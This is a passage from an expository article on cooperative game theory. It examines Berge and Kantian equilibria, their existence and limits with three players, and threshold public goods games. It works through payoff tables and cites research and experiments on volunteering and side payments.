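Randomising doesn't create a Berge equilibrium. Let *p*, *q* and *r* be the probabilities of A1, B1 and C1. The expected rewards are *q* + *r* for player 1, *p* + 1 − *r* for player 2 and 2 − *p* − *q* for player 3. Player 1's reward is highest only if *q* = *r* = 1, and player 2's only if *p* = 1 and *r* = 0. These conditions can't both hold, because player 3 would have to give its point to both players for certain. The total reward also rules out a Berge equilibrium, since each player would need an expected reward of 2, or 6 in all, and there are only 3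 points to give.

The same conflict arises when players pass their rewards round the circle. If each player acts for the next, they choose A1, B2 and C1. If each acts for the previous player, they choose A2, B1 and C2, so every player's action changes.

Sawicki, Pykacz and Bytner (2019) point out in *Berge equilibria in n-person 2-strategy games* that no player can affect their own reward in this game. Every joint policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Every joint policy is also a joint maximum, because the total reward is always 3. The game has infinitely many of both, but no Berge equilibrium. Selfishness can't be the reason it has none, because no player can gain by being selfish.

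The result doesn't depend on this unusual feature. Each player strictly prefers to receive both points, so small changes to the rewards would not remove the conflict. The two-goods game, where every player can affect their own reward, has no Berge equilibrium either, because player 3 can't put their token into both goods.

### How the proof of Nash's theorem breaks down

In a Nash equilibrium, each policy only has to be a best reply for the player who uses it. In a Berge equilibrium with two players, each policy only has to be the best support for the one other player. With three players, each policy has to be part of the best support for two others, who may need different policies from the same player. Because of this possible conflict, we can't combine the players' best supports into a single "best reply" for the whole group, as Nash's proof requires.

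Haller (2024), in *Berge equilibrium, altruism and social welfare*, describes another obstacle. Nash's proof relies on a mixture of two best replies also being a best reply. But when two players support a third, mixing their best joint choices may not give the best support. In Haller's example, each player chooses 0 or 1, and player 1 loses 1 if players 2 and 3 choose differently. Players 2 and 3 can prevent this loss by both choosing 0 or both choosing 1, but if each tosses their own coin to decide, they choose differently half the time.

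Haller's game has no Berge equilibrium, because player 2 is best off only if player 3 chooses 0, and player 3 is best off only if player 2 chooses 1. Letting the players coordinate with a shared coin would not create one. In Bytner's game, each player has only one best support, so there are no mixtures to consider, but these supports require conflicting choices, which is enough to rule out an equilibrium.

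Sawicki and colleagues show why equilibria in which everyone randomises are rare in games with two actions each. With three players, player 1's expected reward is a weighted average of four numbers, one for each combination of the other two players' actions. In a Berge equilibrium, this average must be at least as large as each of the four numbers, so all four must be equal. Player 1 therefore has to satisfy three equations by adjusting a single probability. With two players there would be one equation, and with four there would be seven. In Bytner's game, the four numbers are 2, 1, 1 and 0 whatever player 1 does, so they can never be equal. Sawicki and colleagues also give a three-player game in which the equations have a solution, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 3/5, but they call such equilibria "rather an exception than a rule".

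### When a Berge equilibrium exists

In the one-good linear game, each player is best off if all the others contribute. The players' demands on one another therefore agree, so full contribution is a Berge equilibrium.

More generally, if each player has a policy that is best for every other player whatever anyone else does, these policies together form a Berge equilibrium. To see why, suppose the players other than *i* start with any other combination of policies and switch to these policies one at a time. No switch lowers player *i*'s reward, so the final combination is at least as good for player *i* as the original one.

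Colman and colleagues apply this idea to a family of social dilemmas in which each defector costs every player a fixed amount. Mutual cooperation is then a Berge equilibrium for any number of players. They also say that it is the only Berge equilibrium of *n*-player prisoner's dilemmas in general, which they define as games where defecting is always better for the individual and universal cooperation is better for everyone than universal defection. With three players, these two conditions do not guarantee that result.

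Suppose each player loses 1 by cooperating, and gains 3 if exactly one of the other two cooperates, 2 if both do and 0 if neither does. The gain is smaller when both cooperate because the second helper interferes with the first.

| Others who cooperate | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

Defecting is always better by 1, and universal cooperation gives each player 1 instead of 0, so both conditions hold. But whatever a player does, they are best off when one of the other two is certain to cooperate and the other is certain to defect. A Berge equilibrium would therefore need every pair to contain one cooperator and one defector, which is impossible because two of the three players must make the same choice. The game is a dilemma only in the looser sense, since its highest total, 6, comes from two cooperators and one defector.

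For two-player games with a continuous range of policies, *How to play the games?* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2011) gives sufficient conditions for a Berge equilibrium to exist. As in the usual theorem for Nash equilibria, the sets of policies must be compact and convex, and the rewards must be continuous. But each player's reward must be quasi-concave in the other player's policy instead of the player's own. As the other player's policy moves in one direction, the reward may rise and then fall, but may not fall and then rise.

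Guaranteeing a Berge equilibrium with more players requires further assumptions, which researchers have had trouble getting right. Abalo and Kostreva published the first existence theorems for ordinary games without randomising in 2004 and 2005. Nessah, Larbani and Tazdait found a problem with their assumptions in *A note on Berge equilibrium*. In *A note on the existence of Berge and Berge–Nash equilibria*, Larbani and Nessah showed that the assumptions of two related theorems were not sufficient and proposed a corrected version. Haller notes that Salukvadze and Zhukovskiy claim in a 2020 book that every finite game has a Berge equilibrium with randomising, but the three-player examples contradict this.

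### How hard it is to find one

If players don't randomise, a computer can search for a Berge equilibrium by checking, for each joint action and each player, whether the others could have acted differently to give that player a higher reward. Haller shows that the time this takes grows at most with the square of the size of the reward table. The bottleneck is the size of the table, which holds 24 numbers for three players with two actions each and about 21 million for 20 such players.

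The problem is much harder if players may randomise. Haller reports a 2018 proof by Nahhas and Corley that finding a Berge equilibrium is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In *Berge Equilibria*, Riedel and Torrente (2025) rewrite the conditions as a system of polynomial equations. Standard algebraic algorithms can then determine whether a given game has a Berge equilibrium and, if so, compute it.

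### Asking less of the players

When no Berge equilibrium exists, one option is to weaken the requirement. Schouten, Borm and Hendrickx propose a "unilateral support equilibrium", which Haller describes as a joint policy in which no player, acting alone, could raise any other player's payoff. With two players, this is the same as a Berge equilibrium. With three or more, it is easier to satisfy because the players supporting someone don't have to coordinate.

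The difference matters in the game where a second helper gets in the way. If everyone cooperates with probability 3/4, no player can help another by changing alone. For example, if player 2 cooperates more often, player 1 is more likely to have at least one helper but also more likely to have two, and these effects cancel out. Each player's average reward is 1.5. Two players could still raise the third player's reward by agreeing that exactly one of them will cooperate, so this is not a Berge equilibrium.

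Unilateral support does not help when one player has to choose which of two others to help. In Bytner's game, player 1 can always help player 2 or player 3 by giving them a larger share of the point, so there is no unilateral support equilibrium. The two-goods game has no such equilibrium either, because of player 3's choice.

*Weak Berge Equilibrium in Finite Three-person Games* (2020) proposes a weaker condition, inspired by the medical principle "First do no harm". A joint policy is a weak Berge equilibrium if no player could make one of the others better off without making another worse off. Every finite game has one. If each player instead maximizes the sum of the others' rewards, the resulting game has a Nash equilibrium by Nash's theorem. That equilibrium is a weak Berge equilibrium of the original game, because a player who could help one of the others without harming another could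 also raise the sum.

The price of guaranteed existence is that the condition may rule out very little:

| Three-player game | Berge | Unilateral support | Weak Berge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good | All contribute | All contribute | All contribute |
| Two goods | None | None | Player 1 funds B, player 2 funds A, player 3 funds either or randomises between them |
| Bytner's game | None | None | Every joint policy |
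| Second helper gets in the way | None | All cooperate with probability 3/4 | Several, including two cooperators and one defector |

In the two-goods game, the weak condition makes everyone contribute, which produces the highest total, but it doesn't settle whether player 3 should favour player 1 or player 2. In Bytner's game, it gives the players no guidance.

### Mutual support can lower everyone's reward

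Even when a Berge equilibrium exists, it may not be good for the group. Haller gives the example of a couple with one ticket to a sold-out concert. Each decides whether to go out or stay in. If both go out, they have dinner together and get 4 each. If both stay in, they get 3 each. If only one goes out, that person goes to the concert and gets 8, while the other stays home and gets 2.

Two selfish people both go to the concert and get 4 each. Two people who care only about each other both stay in and get 3 each. Neither pair reaches the joint maximum of 10, which requires exactly one person to go. Swapping the two players' rewards turns this game into a prisoner's dilemma, so mutual altruism does as much damage here as mutual selfishness does in that game.

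With more players, the players' support for each other can itself cause the loss. Haller discusses a model by Crettez and Musy in which countries choose their own laws. Each country wants its law to suit local needs and wants the other countries' laws to be close to its own. A country can help another only by copying its law, so in every Berge equilibrium all the countries have the same law. But a single law never gives the highest total reward in this model, because local needs differ.

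A Berge equilibrium can also be the worst of several Nash equilibria. In one of Haller's three-player games, the only Berge equilibrium gives each player 0.5, while another Nash equilibrium gives them 3, 1 and 1. The better outcome isn't a Berge equilibrium because player 3 could raise player 2's reward, but only by lowering player 1's.

Colman and colleagues use mutual support to explain cooperation in social dilemmas, where it often benefits the players. Its defenders don't claim that it always does, and whether a society could rely on it more widely is a harder question. Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, consider a planner who wants to make a collective decision but doesn't know what people prefer. The planner designs a game whose equilibria must produce exactly the right outcomes under every possible set of preferences.

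Savva and colleagues prove that if people play Berge equilibria and may rank the outcomes in any strict order, the only rules a planner can achieve that never select an outcome when everyone prefers another are dictatorial, meaning that they always follow one fixed person's wishes. If people play Nash equilibria, the same result holds for two people but not for three or more. A third player therefore makes the planner's task easier when people are selfish, but not when they support one another. The paper also shows that a planner can achieve every goal with Nash players that is achievable with Berge players, but not the reverse.

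This result concerns rules that must work for all preferences. It doesn't undermine mutual support in a particular prisoner's dilemma, where the players already know what would help each other.

### Choosing between several Berge equilibria

Players who want to support one another may still fail to coordinate. In the Hi-Lo game, two players get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Both matching outcomes are Berge equilibria, since the best way to support a player who chooses Low is to choose Low too. Colman and colleagues acknowledge that the Berge condition gives the players no reason to choose High.

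In their version of the Stag Hunt, Berge equilibrium does select the better outcome. Two foragers get 7 each, but a forager gets 8 if the other player hunts. Each forager could therefore help the other by hunting, so foraging together is not a Berge equilibrium, and hunting together is the only one. This result depends on the extra point a forager gets when the other player hunts. In the version described earlier, a forager gets 1 whatever the other player does, so foraging together is also a Berge equilibrium.

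Colman and colleagues suggest team reasoning as a remedy. Each player asks what would be best for the group, rather than what the other player needs, and then does their part. In Hi-Lo, this leads both to choose High. But if several joint policies tie for the highest total, as in the original two-goods game, team reasoning doesn't select one of them either.

### Nash or Berge, depending on the game

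The most common objection to Berge equilibrium is that a selfish player can gain by leaving it, as in the giving game. Zhukovskii's student Konstantin Vaisman proposed an extra condition, that each player must get at least as much as they could guarantee for themselves. This doesn't always stop a selfish player from gaining by defecting alone, though Colman and colleagues write that it does. In the giving game, a player can guarantee only 0, so mutual giving meets Vaisman's condition, but a player can still gain by defecting.

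Courtois and colleagues accept that Berge equilibria are not stable in this sense. They propose that people choose, depending on the situation, between a Nash rule of pursuing their own reward and a Berge rule of pursuing the other player's. In their account, people adopt the Berge rule when they expect others to do the same and believe it will make their own lives better. People use the Nash rule in zero-sum games, where helping the other player means losing.

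Their main example is a trust game. Player 1 decides whether to trust player 2. If player 1 doesn't, both get 0. If player 1 does and player 2 honours that trust, each gets *X*. If player 2 exploits it instead, player 1 takes a loss, *Y*, and player 2 gets a gain, *Z*, which is larger than *X*. In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 doesn't trust player 2, so both get nothing. In the Berge equilibrium, player 1 trusts player 2, who honours that trust.

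Suppose a fraction *f* of people follow the Berge rule, but only with partners whom they believe to do the same. Two such people recognise each other with probability *g*, and mistake a Nash player for one of their own with probability *m*. People meet at random and are equally likely to take either role. Their average rewards are:

Berge rule: *fgX* + (1 − *f*)*mY*/2

Nash rule: *fmZ*/2

When *X* = 2, *Y* = −1, *Z* = 4 and half the population follows the Berge rule, following it gives a higher payoff if *g* is more than 1.25 times *m*. If only a tenth follow it, *g* must be more than 3.25 times *m*. So mutual support can serve people's own interests, but the fewer people practise it, the better they must be at recognising one another.

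Haller objects that this doesn't explain cooperation between players who choose simultaneously. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better for a selfish player whatever the other does or believes. Cooperating can be worthwhile if you believe the other player will cooperate only if you do, but that player must be able to see your choice before choosing. For both to cooperate for this reason, each would have to believe that they were moving first, and Courtois and colleagues don't explain how both would come to believe this.

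Even the better of the two rules may also leave both players worse off than necessary. Haller constructs a game in which, if neither player randomises, the Nash equilibrium gives each player 3 and the Berge equilibrium gives each 4, while another outcome gives them 8 and 6.

Courtois and colleagues analyse only games with two players and two actions each. A third player adds a problem that players can't solve by getting better at recognising who follows the Berge rule. In the two-goods game, player 3 could know for certain that both others follow it and still not know which good to fund.

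Another objection, made in *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine, 2017), is that pure altruism is logically inconsistent unless some selfishness balances it. One way to understand this is that if two people each want only what the other wants, neither has a wish for the other to fulfil. Berge equilibrium avoids this form of the problem because the players serve each other's original rewards, which don't depend on anyone's altruism.

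Experiments give the idea some support. Colman and colleagues cite a study by Batson and Ahmad in which people played a prisoner's dilemma after learning that the other player had already defected. Nobody in the control group cooperated, but 45% cooperated in a group that the researchers led to feel empathy for the other player, who had supposedly just been through a painful break-up. Expecting something in return can't explain their cooperation, because the other player had already chosen.

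Other evidence fits Berge equilibrium less well. Courtois and colleagues cite public goods experiments in which 50–65% of people contributed on condition that others did, and fewer than 30% never contributed. In the linear game, a contribution helps the other players just as much when they contribute nothing, so conditional contributors aren't simply doing what is best for others. Haller knew of no experiments designed specifically to test Berge equilibrium.

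## A public good that needs two contributors out of three

In the linear public goods game, each contribution gives the other players the same benefit however many of them contribute. Other goods have a threshold. Suppose a tree has fallen across a lane that three neighbours use, and moving it takes two people. Turning up to help costs 1, and a clear lane is worth 2 to each neighbour. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) uses the name "generalized volunteer's dilemma" for games like this, in which the good appears only if at least *k* of *N* players volunteer.

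| Contributors | Each contributor | Each non-contributor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | – | 3 |

The total is highest, at 4, when exactly two players contribute. A third contribution adds no benefit and lowers the total by 1. There are three joint maxima, one for each player who could be the one not contributing, and that player gets twice as much as each of the others.

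Every joint maximum is a Nash equilibrium. A contributor who withdrew would get 0 instead of 1, because the tree would not be moved, and the third player would get 1 instead of 2 by contributing. No coalition can make all its members better off either, since the third player already has the highest reward in the game and the two contributors can't gain while the third player stays at home. The joint maxima are therefore strong equilibria, which the linear game lacks. The joint maxima are also Berge equilibria, because the others can't give a contributor more than 1 or a non-contributor more than 2.

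So once two players contribute, nobody has a reason to change, whether they care about themselves or about the others. It is hard to get there from no contributions, which is also a Nash equilibrium because a lone contributor gets −1.

However, no joint policy is best for every subgroup. A pair gets its highest total, 3, when the outsider and just one of the pair contribute. If all three pairs got 3, their totals would add up to 9. But that sum counts each player twice, so it can't exceed 8, which is twice the group's highest total of 4.

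### The best policy that all three can share

"Do your part in the joint maximum" is again ambiguous, because there are three joint maxima. If each player privately picks one of them at random and does their part in it, each contributes with probability 2/3. The expected total is then 2.44, less than the 3 from everyone contributing.

More generally, suppose each player contributes with probability *p*. All three contribute with probability *p*³, and exactly two with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), so the good appears with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. It is worth 6 to the group, and contributions cost 3*p* on average. The expected total is therefore

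6(3*p*² − 2*p*³) − 3*p* = 18*p*² − 12*p*³ − 3*p*.

| Probability of contributing | Chance that the good appears | Expected total | Expected reward per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.67 | 74% | 2.44 | 0.81 |
| 0.91 | 98% | 3.13 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 100% | 3 | 1 |

The total peaks where *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/12, at *p* ≈ 0.91. Occasionally not contributing saves some wasted effort, but all three players still contribute 75% of the time, and exactly two contribute only 23% of the time. No value of *p* can give a total of 4, because that requires exactly two contributors every time.

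Selfish players would not keep to this policy, because a player who stays at home while the other two follow it gets 1.65 on average instead of 1.04. In a symmetric equilibrium where players randomise, each must be indifferent between contributing and not. *Not efficient but payoff dominant* (Bolle and Spiller, 2016) shows that this happens when the chance of being decisive equals the cost of contributing divided by the benefit, which is 1/2 here. A player is decisive when exactly one of the other two contributes. If each contributes with probability *p*, the chance of this is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches 1/2 only at *p* = 1/2, where the expected total is 1.5. If contributing cost more, there would be no such equilibrium. If it cost 0.8, there would be two, at *p* of about 0.28 and 0.72.

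### Lotteries, roles and turns

Suppose the neighbours draw a name from a hat, and that person stays at home while the other two move the tree. The total is always 4, and each player averages (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4/3. Nobody gains by ignoring the draw, because each possible draw leads to a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which players act on related signals and none gains by ignoring their own signal.

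If trees keep falling, the neighbours can also use a rota in which each rests every third time. Each then gets 4 over three occasions, again an average of 4/3. They need no threats to keep the rota going, because each occasion's plan is already an equilibrium.

In both cases, all three players follow the same policy, which is to contribute except when it is their turn to rest. They act differently because the policy depends on who they are. Names alone can restore the highest total, for example with a rule that player 3 always rests, but that rule favours player 3. A shared draw alone is not enough, because players who see the same coin but can't be told apart must all contribute with the same probability after heads, and likewise after tails, so their total can't exceed 3.13. Names and a shared draw together give the highest total and equal average rewards.

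Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, describes a protocol that needs no referee. To adapt it to the fallen tree, we number the players 0, 1 and 2. Each player picks one of these numbers at random, and they all announce their picks at the same time. They add up the picks and divide by 3, and the player whose number equals the remainder rests. If the picks are 2, 2 and 1, the sum is 5, which leaves a remainder of 2, so player 2 rests. The draw is fair even if only one player picks at random.

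Istrate uses the protocol for Platonia's Dilemma, in which a player wins a prize only by being the sole entrant. If 20 players randomise privately, their best shared policy is to enter with probability 1/20, and somebody wins only 38% of the time, whereas somebody always wins with the protocol.

The order of moves can also assign roles. If the neighbours decide in turn and each sees the earlier choices, the first can stay at home, knowing that the other two will then do best by helping. Bolle and Spiller cite an experiment by Goren and colleagues in which groups did better at a threshold game when their members moved in sequence.

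Researchers sometimes use the best shared policy as a benchmark, which can understate what a group could achieve. In *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, Merhej, Melo and colleagues (2022) studied simulated players in groups of six, where three contributions avert a possible disaster. To make the highest welfare easier to calculate, they required all players with the same level of risk to use the same policy. With their costs and a 50% risk for everyone, the best shared policy is to contribute with probability 0.84. About five players then contribute on average, although three would be enough if the players could assign roles.

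### What a third player adds

Two players can face much the same problem. Suppose one person is enough to move the tree, with the same cost and benefit as before. The total payoff is 3 if one player volunteers, 2 if both do and 0 if neither does. The two joint maxima, in which only one player volunteers, are both Nash equilibria with unequal payoffs. If both players must use the same policy, the best one is to volunteer with probability 3/4, which gives an expected total of 2.25. If they use a shared coin toss to decide who volunteers, the total is 3 again.

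In this two-player game, the players can't get stuck with nobody volunteering, because either would gain by volunteering alone. If the tree takes two people and there are only two, they can get stuck, but they don't need to assign roles, because the best plan is for both to help. With three players and a threshold of two, both difficulties occur in the same game, because a player needs a partner and the group has to decide whom to leave out. There is also a conflict between pairs, which doesn't occur in the two-player games.

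### Kantian equilibrium

One way to choose a single policy for everyone is the simple Kantian equilibrium, which the economist John Roemer (2015) defines in *How we cooperate … perhaps*. Each player takes the action that they would most like all the players to take. The name refers to Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, to act only on a principle that you could want everyone to follow. Unlike players in a Berge equilibrium, Roemer's players pursue their own rewards, but they compare only outcomes in which everyone acts alike.

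In the threshold game, if a Kantian player doesn't randomise, they contribute, because everyone gets 1 if all contribute and 0 if nobody does. Only two contributions are needed, so one player could be better off not contributing, without making anyone else worse off. A Kantian player who can randomise contributes with probability 0.91.

When players may randomise, every finite symmetric game has a simple Kantian equilibrium, by the same argument that guarantees a joint maximum. Everyone gets the same reward from a shared policy, and that reward has a maximum. But Istrate shows that finding this equilibrium can be much harder than finding the joint maximum. Suppose two players each name a point in a network, and both get 1 if a line joins the two points. The joint maximum is easy to find, because they can name the two ends of any line. If they must use the same random policy, their best option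 is to choose with equal probability from the largest set of points that are all joined to one another. Finding the size of that set is NP-hard.

Roemer proves that Kantian equilibria are Pareto-efficient in a wide class of games in which more effort by one player always helps the others, or always harms them. The Kantian total of 3.13 in the threshold game is consistent with this, because independent randomising can't make all three players better off. Whatever probabilities they choose, the player most likely to contribute would do at least as well if the other two contributed just as often, and so can't expect more than the Kantian payoff of 1.04 per player. The joint maxima have a higher total but give the contributors only 1 each. The lottery makes everyone better off, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

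The same loss occurs in some two-player prisoner's dilemmas. In Roemer's version, mutual cooperation gives each player 0 and mutual defection gives each −*b*. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets −*c*. When *c* is below 1, the total payoff is highest when exactly one player defects, and Kantian players cooperate only some of the time. With *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5, they cooperate with probability 0.58 and get an average payoff of about 0.10 each. If they tossed a shared coin to decide who defects, they would average 0.25 each.

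Kantian players can do worse still in games where doing more of an action sometimes helps the other player and sometimes harms them. In Roemer's example, each member of a couple gets 1 if they attend their own favourite event together and 0.75 if they attend the other's favourite together. If each goes alone to their own favourite, they get 0.01 each, and if each goes alone to the other's, they get nothing. The Kantian equilibrium gives them 0.44 each, while other independent choices give them 0.45 and 0.60. Istrate argues that the natural Kantian policy here is to toss a shared coin, which would give them 0.875 each.

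### Unequal players

A simple Kantian equilibrium usually doesn't exist if the players differ. Suppose contributing costs player 3 only 0.5 in the threshold game. Player 3 would like everyone to contribute with probability 0.96, while the other two still prefer 0.91, so no single policy is everyone's favourite.

*Kantian Equilibrium* (Roemer, 2010) gives a definition that allows for such differences. Players may contribute different amounts, and in equilibrium none of them would want everyone's contribution to grow or shrink by the same factor. For example, a fisher should fish 10% longer only if they would want all the fishers to do the same. In a later variant, everyone adds or subtracts the same amount instead. In Roemer's models, the multiplying rule gives an efficient result when fishers keep their own catch, and the adding rule does so when hunters share theirs equally. But Roemer acknowledges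 that the multiplying rule rests on the assumption that a fisher with a faster boat deserves a larger catch, and that it isn't obvious why a fishing community would accept this.

The result also depends on the point from which players measure their contributions. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, prove that in a broad class of social dilemmas, any efficient outcome in which everyone contributes is a Kantian equilibrium for some set of minimum contributions. For example, suppose two players each get 1 from every unit either of them contributes, and contributing *x* costs the contributor *x*²/2. Selfish players contribute 1 each and get 1.5. If player 1 must contribute at least 0.5 and player 2 at least 2.5, and the Kantian test applies only to contributions above those minimums, then contributions of 1.5 and 3 are a Kantian equilibrium. Player 1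 gets 3.375 and player 2 gets 0. So Kantian reasoning doesn't settle how to divide the gains. Sloev and Lianos see this as an advantage, because a society can choose the division it considers fair and still reach an efficient outcome.

### Is it rational to act as a Kantian?

Critics object that a player's choice doesn't cause the others to make the same one. Istrate cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who calls such reasoning a form of magical thinking. Istrate replies that people do reason this way, so it is worth studying whether or not it is rational.

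Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, defend the same policy on different grounds. They argue that equally rational players in identical positions will reach the same conclusion, and that each should take this into account. The game theorist Ken Binmore had objected that earlier arguments of this kind consider only outcomes in which everyone acts alike, which turns individual decisions into a collective one. Sasidevan and Sinha reply that their players use the same probability but may act differently, so every outcome remains possible. This answers only part of the objection, because the players still can't consider using different probabilities, which the joint maxima of the threshold game require.

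Kantians can also be exploited. If one of the three neighbours always stays at home and the other two contribute with probability 0.91, the first averages 1.65 and the others 0.74 each. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) proposes applying the Kantian test only to contributions above the selfish level. In the two-player example with costs of *x*²/2, a Kantian who measures contributions from zero gives about 1.62 to a selfish partner's 1, and gets 1.31 to the partner's 2.12. If the Kantian measures from 1, the selfish partner's extra contribution is zero and stays zero when scaled up, so the Kantian also contributes 1 and both get 1.5. Two Kantians can still contribute 2 each and get 2 each. In the threshold game, the lottery solves the problem more simply, because nobody can gain by cheating.

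Roemer replies that many people are conditional Kantians, who act this way only if they trust enough others to do so. Each person has a threshold, the share of others they must see cooperating before they join in. If nobody's threshold is zero, a community of conditional Kantians can remain stuck with no cooperation. Roemer calls people with a threshold of zero "saints" and suggests that successful cooperation usually needs a few of them to start it.

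As evidence, Roemer points to an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and colleagues in which one player could send money that grew before it reached a second player, who could return some. The Kantian policy is to send everything and split the total equally. The first player sent everything in 11 of 34 pairs, but the second player returned an equal share in only three of those 11. Sending everything doesn't prove that someone is a Kantian, since a selfish person who expected a generous return would do it too.

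A threshold makes it especially tempting to stay at home, even though one person's help can be decisive. Wieland (2024), in *Kantian Free Riding*, imagines one of a thousand fishers who have agreed to clean a lake. The fisher reasons that helping is a waste because either enough others will do their part or too many won't. This overlooks the case in which exactly one more contributor is needed. If three neighbours each toss a coin to decide whether to contribute, each faces that case half the time. If a thousand fishers did the same with a threshold of 500, each would face it about 2.5% of the time.

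### What people do

In the symmetric Nash equilibrium of a volunteer's dilemma where helping costs half the benefit, each player volunteers with probability 50% in a pair and 29% in a trio. Adding the third player also lowers the chance that anyone volunteers, from 75% to 65%. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the prediction that each person volunteers less in a larger group, but typically don't find that the group fails more often.

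When a good takes several contributors, people who can't talk to each other often end up with too few or too many. van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983), in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, found that 35% of silent groups had too few contributors and slightly over half of the successful ones had too many. So fewer than a third had exactly the right number. Groups that could talk decided who would contribute, and they always produced the good. The researchers suggest that choosing contributors works because each one knows the good depends on them.

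Simple messages don't help as much. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991), in *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, ran a two-out-of-three game where each player privately knew how much they would give up by contributing. Letting players send a yes-or-no message first had mixed results. They paid close attention to the messages they received but were less systematic in what they sent. Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy (2017), in *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games*, compared yes-or-no messages, numerical messages and free text chat. Their 2015 working paper reports that with three players and a threshold of two, only free chat brought significant gains, which raised efficiency to the theoretical limit.

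Without communication, people seem to come closer to a shared random policy than to assigned roles. Bolle and Spiller had groups of four play games that required one, two, three or four contributors. Contributing cost 40% of the benefit, and players had new partners in each of eight rounds. In the best symmetric equilibrium, each player contributes with probability 0.26 when one contributor is needed, 0.46 when two are, 0.78 when three are, and 1 when all four are. The researchers modelled behaviour as a mixture of several ways of playing. The best symmetric equilibrium had a weight of 49%, and the equilibrium with the highest total payoff had a weight of zero, even though differences in the players' costs could have helped them assign roles. When all four had to contribute, leaving no roles to assign, 74–93% did. In a companion experiment, Spiller and Bolle concluded that no theory in which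 all players behave alike could explain the results.

Groups that stay together have more chance to develop roles. In *Take one for the team!*, Diekmann and Przepiorka study how norms about who volunteers can emerge without discussion in a volunteer's dilemma. When everyone has the same costs and benefits, groups often take turns. When one member has a lower cost of volunteering than the others, that person usually ends up doing most of it.

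## When the highest total leaves one player worse off

In the threshold game, the two contributors at a joint maximum get less than the player who rests, but more than they would if nobody contributed. If some players' contributions produce more than others', a contributor can end up worse off than if nobody contributed.

In this example of a public goods game, a token from player 1 returns 0.5 to each of the three players, while a token from player 2 or 3 returns 0.3 to each. The players might be building a shared wall, with player 1 an experienced builder and the others beginners. Players 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so the table omits rows that only swap their choices.

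| Who contributes | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Player 2 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A player who contributes a token worth 1 gets back less than 1, so keeping it is the dominant strategy and the only Nash equilibrium is that nobody contributes. Player 1's token returns 1.5 to the group as a whole, while each of the other two players' tokens returns 0.9. The total payoff is therefore highest when only player 1 contributes, but player 1 then loses 0.5.

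Game theorists call an outcome individually rational if every player gets at least as much as they could secure on their own. Any player here can secure 0, the Nash reward, by keeping their token. The joint maximum gives one player less than that, so it is not individually rational. Universal contribution is individually rational, and it is also what the players would choose if each did what is best for all the others.

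The players can get a slightly higher total than universal contribution gives without leaving anyone with a negative average payoff. Suppose player 1 always contributes and the others each contribute with probability *q*. Player 1 gets 0.6*q* − 0.5 on average, each of the others gets 0.5 − 0.4*q*, and the total is 0.5 − 0.2*q*. The total falls as *q* rises, so the best choice is the lowest *q* that leaves player 1 with at least 0, which is 5/6. Player 1 then gets 0, the others get 1/6 each, and the total is 1/3. If player 1 contributed less often, the total would shrink in proportion.

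In effect, players 2 and 3 compensate player 1 with their tokens. A token from either of them gives player 1 0.3 but lowers their combined payoff by 0.4. The guarantee also holds only on average. In 11 plays out of 36, at least one of them keeps their token and player 1 ends up below 0. If nobody may fall below 0 in any single play, the highest total is 0.3, reached when everyone contributes.

The highest total can leave one player worse off even with only two players. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes a game in which each player chooses A or B. They get 0 each if both choose A, and −2 each if they choose differently. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3. Player 2 does better with A whatever player 1 does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose A. The total is highest, at 7, when both choose B,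 but player 2 is then worse off than at the equilibrium.

### Paying the contributor

Suppose players 2 and 3 each promise to pay player 1 a third of a point if player 1 contributes. Player 1 then gets −0.5 + 2/3 = 1/6 by contributing, and each of the others gets 0.5 − 1/3 = 1/6. The total is still 0.5 because the payments only move points between players. Contributing is now dominant for player 1, and keeping their tokens is still dominant for the others, so the joint maximum is now an equilibrium.

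The promise has to be binding and conditional. If players 2 and 3 paid in advance unconditionally, player 1 would do best to take the money and keep the token. The rewards must also be in a transferable form, like money, that all players value equally.

The game doesn't require an equal split. Player 1 needs more than 0.5 in total to gain from contributing, and players 2 and 3 would each gain from any payment below 0.5. Neither can profitably cover player 1's payment alone, so they depend on each other, but each has a reason to pay less than their share. If player 3 has promised 1/3, player 2 needs to add only slightly more than 1/6 and still gains almost 1/3.

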